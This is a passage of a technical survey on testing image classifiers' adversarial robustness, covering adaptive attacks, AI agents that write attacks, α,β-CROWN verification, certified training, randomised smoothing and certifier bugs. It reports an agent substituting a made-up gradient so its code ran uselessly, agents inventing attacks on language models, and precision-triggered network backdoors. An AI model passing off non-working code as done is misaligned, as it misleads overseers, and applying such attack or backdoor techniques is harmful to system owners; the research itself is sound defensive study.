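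The argument for adaptive attacks is that no fixed set of attacks can reliably test every defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, gave a score about 51 points too high for the defence "ensemble everything everywhere". AutoAttack's popularity also creates a selection problem. If researchers try many designs and publish the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they will tend to pick designs that happen to defeat those four attacks, even if they don't intend to cheat.

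For a deterministic network with ordinary adversarial training, the standard suite, AutoAttack, is usually close to the best known attack, and an evaluator can rely on it after running the checks. But Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. If a model uses randomness, purifies its inputs or contains steps without useful gradients, the AutoAttack score is only a starting point, and a claim of robustness needs a serious adaptive attack. It is best to publish both the AutoAttack score, for comparison with other models, and the accuracy that remains after all attacks, as the estimate of robustness.

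### AI agents that write the attacks

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work because an expert has to study each defence. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write and run code. AI agents could greatly reduce this work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. It includes 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a course that teaches people to attack them. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual limits on how much each may change. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

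| Model | Published code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 of 51 | 18 of 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 of 51 | 13 of 24 |

The exercises use the same kinds of defence, so most of the difference comes from the messiness of real research code. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

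The researchers split the work into four stages and counted how many of the 51 defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one. It got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, made a successful one-step attack on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. In one case, an agent replaced an awkward step with a made-up gradient that just added up the pixels, so the code ran but the gradient was useless. Agents never correctly repaired gradients that existed but pointed the wrong way, which is the main skill an adaptive attack requires.

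These results date from March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the two in the table. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help invented attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents started with a library of attacks and a program that scored each new one, and they could test and revise their own ideas. Because they attacked language models, the result doesn't show how many of the 51 image defences a current agent would break, but it weakens the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

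Image defences suit this kind of automation because a program can easily check whether each adversarial example works. An evaluator can therefore use an agent's examples without trusting its explanation of how it found them. If the agent finds none, the evaluator still has to work out whether the model is robust or the attack was broken. The checks above apply to the agent's code too.

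## Proving robustness with α,β-CROWN

When every attack on an image has failed, a verifier may be able to determine whether the image has an adversarial example. It calculates a lower bound on the margin across the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the model classifies every point in the set correctly. α,β-CROWN is an open-source verifier from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and it won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. It replaces the nonlinear parts of a network with straight lines to get a quick bound, then splits the problem into smaller cases if the bound is too loose.

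### The question, the inputs and the three outcomes

For an image with a known correct class, the verifier has to determine whether

min over x in the perturbation set of margin(x) > 0.

On a ten-class problem the verifier checks nine differences between logits, one for each wrong class, and all nine have to stay positive.

α,β-CROWN needs a network, a property file and a time limit. The network is usually in ONNX, a format to which PyTorch and other frameworks can export. The property file, in a format named VNN-LIB, gives the range of each input and then the condition that a counterexample would meet. For a network with one input between −1 and 1 whose only output is the margin, the file reads:

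```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (<= Y_0 0))
```

A run has three possible outcomes:

- **Proved** (`unsat`, for unsatisfiable). No input in the range meets the condition, so the margin is positive throughout. The good result has a negative name because the file describes a failure.
- **Counterexample found** (`sat`). The verifier returns an input that meets the condition.
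- **Undecided** (`unknown` or `timeout`). The verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit.

The *abCROWN* page in the documentation for CTRAIN, a library for training verifiable classifiers, shows how to prepare a whole test set. The library exports the model and writes one property file per image. Each pixel can vary by up to ε from its original value, within the valid limits. The output condition is that at least one wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, so an exact tie counts as a counterexample. As with an attack, if normalisation happens outside the network, the evaluator must convert ε and the valid limits to the normalised scale.

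The verifier reads its settings from a short file, and any setting the file leaves out keeps its default:

```yaml
general:
  device: cuda
model:
  onnx_path: classifier.onnx
  input_shape: [-1, 3, 32, 32]
specification:
  vnnlib_path: image_0.vnnlib
bab:
  timeout: 600
```

The command `python abcrown.py --config run.yaml` starts the run. The limit of 600 seconds per image is the default in CTRAIN.

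### Interval bounds

A very small network is enough to show how each part of α,β-CROWN works. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both compute ReLU(x). The margin is

0.25 + h₁ − h₂.

The two units always cancel, so the true margin is 0.25 everywhere. The verifier has to establish this from bounds.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value of every unit, layer by layer. Here x lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75, so the proof fails.

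That value would require h₁ to be 0 while h₂ is 1, which can't happen because both units have the same input. Interval bounds include this impossible combination because they give each unit's range but not how the units vary together. They are sound and take very little compute, but their errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### CROWN's linear bounds

CROWN keeps the connection between units by bounding each of them with linear functions of the input. It first needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the number z that enters each ReLU. No approximation is needed if l is at least 0, because the ReLU then always outputs z, or if u is at most 0, because it then always outputs 0.

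If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, which means that it is on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. CROWN then encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin.

To bound the margin, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces a unit that adds to the margin with its lower line and a unit that subtracts from the margin with its upper line, so the result can only underestimate the true margin. In the example, αx replaces h₁ and (x + 1)/2 replaces h₂:

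margin ≥ 0.25 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + (α − 1/2)x.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the replacement for each layer until only the input is left. As with the linear classifier in the first section, the lowest value over an ℓ∞ box is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Here the centre is 0 and ε is 1, so the bound is

−0.25 − |α − 1/2|.

With a lower slope of 0 or 1, this gives −0.75, no better than interval bounds.

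Looser ranges for the hidden units give a looser final bound, because the upper line then lies further above the ReLU. At z = 0, the gap is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1 and 1 for a range of −2 to 2. CROWN calculates the hidden units' ranges with the same backward procedure, starting from each unit in turn.

### Choosing the slopes (α)

Every lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the slope that gives the highest one. In the example, this is α = 1/2, which makes the x terms cancel and raises the bound to −0.25. A real network has a slope for every unstable ReLU, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent on the bound. It can stop at any time because suboptimal slopes still give a valid bound.

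Good slopes are sometimes enough for a proof. The two-pixel network on which FGSM failed has the margin 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 0.43) and the original input (0.50, 0.40). With ε = 0.06, the number entering its ReLU lies between −0.09 and 0.03, so the ReLU is unstable. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.02 and a slope of 1 gives −0.17. With a slope of 1/3, the x₂ terms cancel, which leaves

margin ≥ 0.57 − x₁ ≥ 0.57 − 0.56 = 0.01.

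This proves that the input has no adversarial example within 0.06.

In the one-input example, no slope can raise the bound above −0.25. At x = 0, the lines allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/2 at the same time, although both units are really 0 there.

### Branch and bound

If the bound is negative, the verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the example, the simplest division is at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs are on, so the margin is 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. For x between −1 and 0, both are off, and the margin is again 0.25. The two cases cover every input and both bounds are positive, so the verifier has proved the property.

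The same split helps interval bounds much less. For x between 0 and 1, they still allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the bound stays at −0.75. Getting a positive bound would require dividing that half into at least five pieces, because the bound on each piece is 0.25 minus its width.

Dividing the inputs works well when there are few of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and halving the range of each just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases. For image classifiers, α,β-CROWN therefore usually splits on the state of an unstable ReLU, with one case in which it is on and one in which it is off. The procedure runs as follows:

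1. Bound the margin in every open case. The GPU handles many cases at once.
2. Close each case with a positive bound.
3. In each remaining case, pick an unstable ReLU whose approximation seems to loosen the bound most, and split on it.
4. Repeat until no case is open, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the method is practical only if the verifier can resolve most of them after a few splits.

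### Using the split conditions (β)

A split on a ReLU gives the verifier new information about the input, and β-CROWN is the part that uses it. Suppose the first unit of the example is on, so x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x. If the verifier keeps the second unit's original range of −1 to 1, the bound becomes

margin ≥ 0.25 + x − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + x/2.

Over the whole range, this bound falls to −0.75 at x = −1, which is outside the case where the first unit is on (x ≥ 0). The verifier accounts for this by subtracting βx from the bound, where β ≥ 0. When x ≥ 0, the subtraction can't raise the bound, so the lowest value over the whole range is still a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.25.

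For each split, the verifier subtracts the ReLU's input multiplied by a separate β, and it adjusts all the β values along with the slopes. This lets it use the split conditions without calling a slower general-purpose solver.

The case where the first unit is off also gives −0.25, so splitting one unit doesn't improve on the bound from the best slope. The verifier has to split the second unit too, which makes four cases. In two of them, both units have the same state and the margin is exactly 0.25. In the other two, one unit is on and the other is off, which is possible only at x = 0, and suitable β values also give a bound of 0.25.

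### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every possible counterexample must satisfy but that excludes some combinations that the straight lines allow. In the example, h₂ ≤ h₁ is a cutting plane, and adding it gives a bound of 0.25 without any split.

For a real network, α,β-CROWN has to find useful inequalities itself. One component, GCP-CROWN, can take them from a mixed-integer solver, a general program for problems that combine linear constraints with on/off choices. Another, BICCOS, derives them from cases that branch and bound has already proved. For example, if the verifier has proved that no counterexample has units 3 and 8 on and unit 5 off, an inequality that excludes this combination can tighten the bounds in the remaining cases.

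For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, as Tjeng and colleagues did. It first uses its own bounds to narrow the range of each unit.

### Clip-and-Verify

Splitting the first unit of the example gained nothing because the second unit kept its old range. Recalculating every range after every split would solve this, but it is slow because a network has far more hidden units than outputs. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) describe a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, where recalculation can take 10 seconds per case. Verifiers therefore usually calculate the ranges once, at the start, and keep them.

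Clip-and-Verify, which the team added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, updates the ranges with little computation. It turns each split into a linear constraint on the input. In the example, "the first unit is on" means x ≥ 0, so the input range shrinks to [0, 1]. The second unit is then always on too, and the bound reaches 0.25 after one split.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.75 |
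| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | −0.75 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1/2 | −0.25 |
| First unit split, second unit's range unchanged | −0.25 |
| Both units split | 0.25 |
| First unit split, with clipping | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 |

With more than one input, the constraint usually cuts off a corner of the box, and there are two ways to use it. Suppose two inputs both lie between 0 and 1, and a split implies that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the allowed points, so both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. A hidden unit that computes x₁ + x₂ then has an upper bound of 1 instead of 2. Complete clipping applies the exact constraint when it bounds each unit, which gives an upper bound of 0.5.

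Relaxed clipping needs only one formula per input. On the three-layer network above, updating the ranges this way takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10. For every unit it tightens, complete clipping must minimise a linear function over a box under a linear constraint. Zhou and colleagues reduce this to choosing a single multiplier, like β above. The best multiplier always lies at one of n known points, where n is the number of inputs, so sorting the points is enough to find it. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

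Complete clipping reduced the number of cases most on a benchmark of controllers for physical systems, from 142 million to 5.3 million, or by 96%. The running time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took longer. On a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping was faster there, at 1,194 seconds.

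Complete clipping can let α,β-CROWN solve very hard problems that it would otherwise leave unsolved. For one drone controller, the verifier had no answer after three days without clipping, but finished in about 29 hours with complete clipping, after examining nearly 1.5 billion cases.

### How much each part adds on image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues also measured verified accuracy on small convolutional networks, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. In the table, "cuts" are the cutting planes from BICCOS, and the last column is an upper bound on the verified accuracy any verifier could reach.

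| Network | β-CROWN | With cuts | With cuts and clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 55.0% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 63.5% |

Cutting planes add 4 to 6 points on these networks, and clipping adds at most one more. On the first three, clipping mainly saves time. On CNN-B-Adv, for example, it cut the average time per proved image from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds. These averages leave out the undecided images, on which a verifier spends the most time, so they understate how long a full evaluation takes.

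The rows also show that verified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model. The MNIST network's verified accuracy rose 5 points without any change to its weights. A published figure should therefore come with the verifier's name and version, the settings, the hardware and the time limit per image.

### From verdicts to verified accuracy

To compute verified accuracy, the evaluator runs the verifier on the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, then divides the number proved robust by the total number of test images. Undecided images count as not verified, as do those with a counterexample.

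Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include results for six convolutional networks whose training was meant to make them easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. For two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, the outcomes were:

| | CNN-7 | Wider CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
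| Misclassified without an attack | 1,646 | 1,463 |
| Counterexample found | 1,092 | 1,076 |
| Undecided | 658 | 1,433 |
| Proved | 6,604 | 6,028 |
| Verified accuracy | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Proved or undecided | 72.62% | 74.61% |

True robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two rows, because each undecided image may or may not be robust. The first network's verified accuracy is almost 6 points higher, but its range of 66.04% to 72.62% lies within the wider network's range of 60.28% to 74.61%, so the wider network could be more robust. The wider network is harder to verify, with more than twice as many undecided images.

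An evaluator should therefore publish the number of undecided images along with the verified accuracy. A longer time limit or a better verifier can prove some of these images robust, which raises the lower bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack can find counterexamples for others, which lowers the upper bound.

Undecided images also take a lot of computing time. At 1,000 seconds each, the wider network's 1,433 undecided images would occupy one machine for nearly 17 days. CTRAIN lets the evaluator resume an interrupted run or divide the test set among several machines. By default, it multiplies the running time of each undecided image by ten as a penalty for comparing verifier settings, so an evaluator who wants the actual time has to divide by ten.

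### Results in the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample, nothing for an undecided instance and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

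*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools, scoring 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. It solved 2,575 instances, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,082. The benchmarks included residual networks for CIFAR-100, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

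The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, for a maximum of 2,400 points. The leading results were:

| Tool | Points | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%, and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several established methods, including adjustable ReLU slopes and branch and bound on a GPU, and it had no wrong answers.

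Another entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes, because it doesn't use it. SuperSimple runs PGD to look for counterexamples, then tries CROWN with fixed and adjusted slopes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

Developers chose the settings for their own tools in the competition, so α,β-CROWN may solve fewer instances with default settings than it did there.

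### Which networks remain out of reach

A network's parameter count poorly predicts whether α,β-CROWN can verify it. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
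| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Fully connected networks on small images | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| Two small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16, the largest network, caused no difficulty, but 77 images remained undecided for the two transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some VGG16 instances let only a single pixel change, and such a small perturbation set leaves most ReLUs stable. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The images remained undecided even though the developers had already made both transformers easier to verify, with only two or three layers, and the test used ε = 1/255, an eighth of the standard CIFAR-10 limit.

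A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer images. This result needs confirmation, because no other tool proved more than 123 and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. ACT's result also accounts for most of the points that α,β-CROWN missed, because the rescaling gave ACT 100 points on the transformer benchmark and α,β-CROWN 61.5.

The α,β-CROWN team made the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks harder by removing images that plain CROWN could prove robust, so the share of instances solved isn't a verified accuracy. On the remaining CIFAR-100 images, the verifier typically took about a second to find a counterexample and 3 to 30 seconds to complete a proof.

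Training has a large effect on how many images a verifier can decide. Ladner and colleagues report that only 1.3% of the images were undecided for the two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be verifiable at 8/255. But these networks have clean accuracies of only about 57%, far below the top CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, and verified accuracies of about 35%. Networks trained this way can still be hard to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances in a benchmark that covered all six networks and was designed to include many difficult instances.

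The largest ordinary image classifiers that α,β-CROWN can currently handle are therefore residual networks with a few million parameters, for which it settles many images but leaves others undecided. The benchmarks included no models like the WideResNets and large transformers at the top of RobustBench, which are far bigger and weren't trained to be verifiable. Complete verification of those models at the standard limits isn't yet feasible.

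## What a failed attack and a proof each establish

Croce and Hein tested the MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues (2020) with AutoAttack. At ε = 0.3, the network's verified accuracy is 93.32%, only 0.64 percentage points below its accuracy under attack. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 are proven robust, 604 have a known misclassification, and 64 are undecided.

The range was wider before AutoAttack, when Zhang and colleagues reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, 3.06 points above the verified accuracy. The stronger attack narrowed the range by about four fifths without any change to the model or the proofs.

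### The two numbers on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, models with proofs score much lower under attack than the best models, which have no proofs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports accuracy under attack and proven accuracy for pairs of small convolutional networks. The teacher in each pair had ordinary adversarial training. The student has the same architecture and learned to imitate the teacher under attack, with an extra loss term that favours networks a verifier can handle. The researchers call this method AD-CERT and used α,β-CROWN for the proofs.

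| Test | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

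The verified accuracies of zero are rough estimates. The verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which only rules out a verified accuracy above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Still, the teachers are clearly much harder to verify than the students.

On MNIST, the student's proofs come with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it loses 20 points of clean accuracy and 5 points under attack. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, by an average of 7.6 points on this test according to Bunzel, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The student's 20-point loss is in addition to that.

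The top model on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the student's accuracy on unmodified images. The highest verified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this test is 40.39%, for a network called SortNet. The RobustBench model's true robust accuracy could be that low only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for 45% of the images the model classified correctly under attack. Misses on that scale have happened with masked gradients, but they would be surprising for a deterministic network with ordinary adversarial training. The RobustBench model is therefore probably more robust than SortNet, although nobody has proved it. SortNet is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee for individual images.

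### Why networks that are easy to verify lose accuracy

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss in each perturbation set, but finding that loss takes too much computation. Adversarial training uses the loss at a point found by PGD, which can be lower than the worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, usually computed from interval bounds. Training can reduce this bound by making the network more robust, but also by making it simpler and therefore easier to bound.

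The one-input network from the previous section shows the second effect. Its margin, 0.25 + h₁ − h₂, is always 0.25 because the two hidden units cancel, but the interval bound is −0.75. If training reduces the weight on both units from 1 to 0.2, the bound rises to 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 and the proof succeeds, even though the true margin hasn't changed.

Smaller weights don't hurt this toy network, because its two units cancel completely. In a useful network, such units would cancel only partly, and the difference between them could help to tell a cat from a dog. Smaller weights would shrink that difference too. Interval bounds also get looser with every layer, so the pressure towards small weights increases with depth.

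Training with linear bounds like CROWN's consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, even though the linear bounds are tighter. According to earlier work cited by Melis and colleagues, this is because the loss becomes less continuous and harder to minimise when the bounds are tight.

Recent methods mix the two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss on PGD examples).

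AD-CERT has the same form but replaces the second loss with imitation of the teacher. Lowering α on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so training doesn't prove that the classifier's decisions hold, and a verifier has to check them afterwards.

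These refinements have helped much more at small ε. At 2/255, AD-CERT raises verified accuracy from plain interval training's 55.99% to 65.08%, but at 8/255 only from 35.28% to 35.84%. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with 300 trials each per test and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between clean and verified accuracy. At 8/255 the methods differed modestly, and the oldest was still among the best when clean accuracy mattered most. They conclude that progress at larger ε has stalled.

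They also criticise the field's common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings on separate validation images instead, every trade-off curve got worse. Each proof in the older papers still holds for its own image, but the percentages are too optimistic as forecasts for new images.

### Networks with a built-in limit on change

SortNet is designed to avoid the problem of loose bounds. A function is Lipschitz if its output can change by at most a constant L times the change in its input. SortNet has L = 1, so no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A margin above 2ε between the top two logits therefore proves that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot change the classification. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art"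 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

For example, the linear classifier from the first section has weights (2, −1), so its margin changes by at most √5, or about 2.24, per unit of ℓ2 distance. The test point with a margin of 0.25 is therefore safe within a distance of 0.25/2.24 = 0.11. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, notes that such a certificate requires only one run of the model. Almost every standard network has some Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Limiting this constant also restricts what a network can learn, and SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%.

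A certificate covers only the distance it was calculated for. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz network with a verified accuracy of 42.5% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.42 (108/255). Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, its accuracy falls to 21.0%. The two results are compatible because the ℓ∞ attack can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74.

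### How to read a wide gap

The gap between adversarial and verified accuracy has two parts:

adversarial − verified = (adversarial − true) + (true − verified).

The first part is images with adversarial examples that the attack missed, and the second is robust images that the verifier couldn't prove robust. The complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues settled every image for the MNIST network in the first section. Missed adversarial examples accounted for 9.76 points of that network's 23.27-point gap, and loose bounds accounted for the other 13.51.

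The true value is usually unknown, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Melis and colleagues retrained a competing method, CC-DIST, under the same conditions as AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 69.97% against 68.38%, but lower verified accuracy, 59.80% against 65.20%. Either network could be more robust, but AD-CERT's was proven robust on more inputs.

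Further work on the undecided images can show which part of the gap is larger. Finding many new adversarial examples suggests that the original attack was weak, while proving many more images robust suggests that the original bounds were loose.

AutoAttack missed successful attacks on a recent RobustBench model, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leaderboard's top network. The model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the highest in Bunzel's comparison, and MeanSparse seemed to add 1.57 points of robustness. An adaptive version of Auto-PGD, which replaces the operation's gradient with an approximation, then lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score.

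Giving a verifier more time per image often changes the results little. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 trade-off curves unchanged. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

The comparison is also an easy way to test the software. If an attack finds a valid adversarial example for an image that the verifier has "proved" safe, the verifier has a bug or the two programs tested different things.

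### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are far too large to verify. It turns the network into a new classifier that takes a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the network on each copy and record only the predicted class.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

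Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p of getting each vote, with p above one half. Then no change to the image with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time, or 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

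The formula assumes that the class loses votes as fast as possible. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The class loses the most votes when a flat boundary perpendicular to the move separates the copies that vote for it from the rest. The probability of a vote for the class then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, this probability is still at least 75% after a move of 0.3, and it can't fall to one half before d reaches 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or architecture, so predicted labels are enough.

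The guarantee is statistical because an evaluator can only estimate p from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes a typical procedure for CIFAR-10, which uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower bound on p, with up to a 0.1% chance of error. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains. To establish a bound of 0.9, about 9,100 of the 10,000 copies have to receive that label. At that error rate, a set of 10,000 certificates could contain about ten false ones.

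The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify, so developers usually train the network on noisy images.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is small by the standards of an ℓ∞ test. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255. The radius would have to be 1.74 to cover the standard 8/255.

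The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network. An auditor could send noisy images to a company's API and calculate a radius, but that radius would not apply to a service that classifies each image once, without noise. The company would have to deploy the vote, which means running the network many times per image. The computation required is falling, though. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, with up to 10,000 samples.

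### Bugs in the programs that issue proofs

A mathematical proof is final, but a verifier is a program and can have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. In an ordinary MNIST network with no robust training, they repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's decisions stay the same, but the certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

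In that case an attack exposed the bug. A false proof is harder to catch when attacks fail as well, because nobody knows the right answer. SoundnessBench is a collection of test problems for verifiers with known answers. It uses networks trained to misclassify particular points inside the perturbation set and to keep ordinary attacks from finding them. A verifier that reports a proof on such a problem must therefore be wrong.

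One remedy is to prove that the certifier is correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote one in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical specification, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the certifier. Another remedy is for a verifier to record the steps of each proof so that a much smaller program can check them. Both protect against bugs in the verifier, but neither ensures that the deployed network computes the same function as the network in the proof.

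### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor, the software and the number of images in a batch.

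Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors from such sums. They gave an MNIST network an extra neuron that calculates the sum above and changes the network's predictions if the result indicates a particular precision. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. A second backdoor depended on the order of the additions. On a GPU running PyTorch, the network with this backdoor had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

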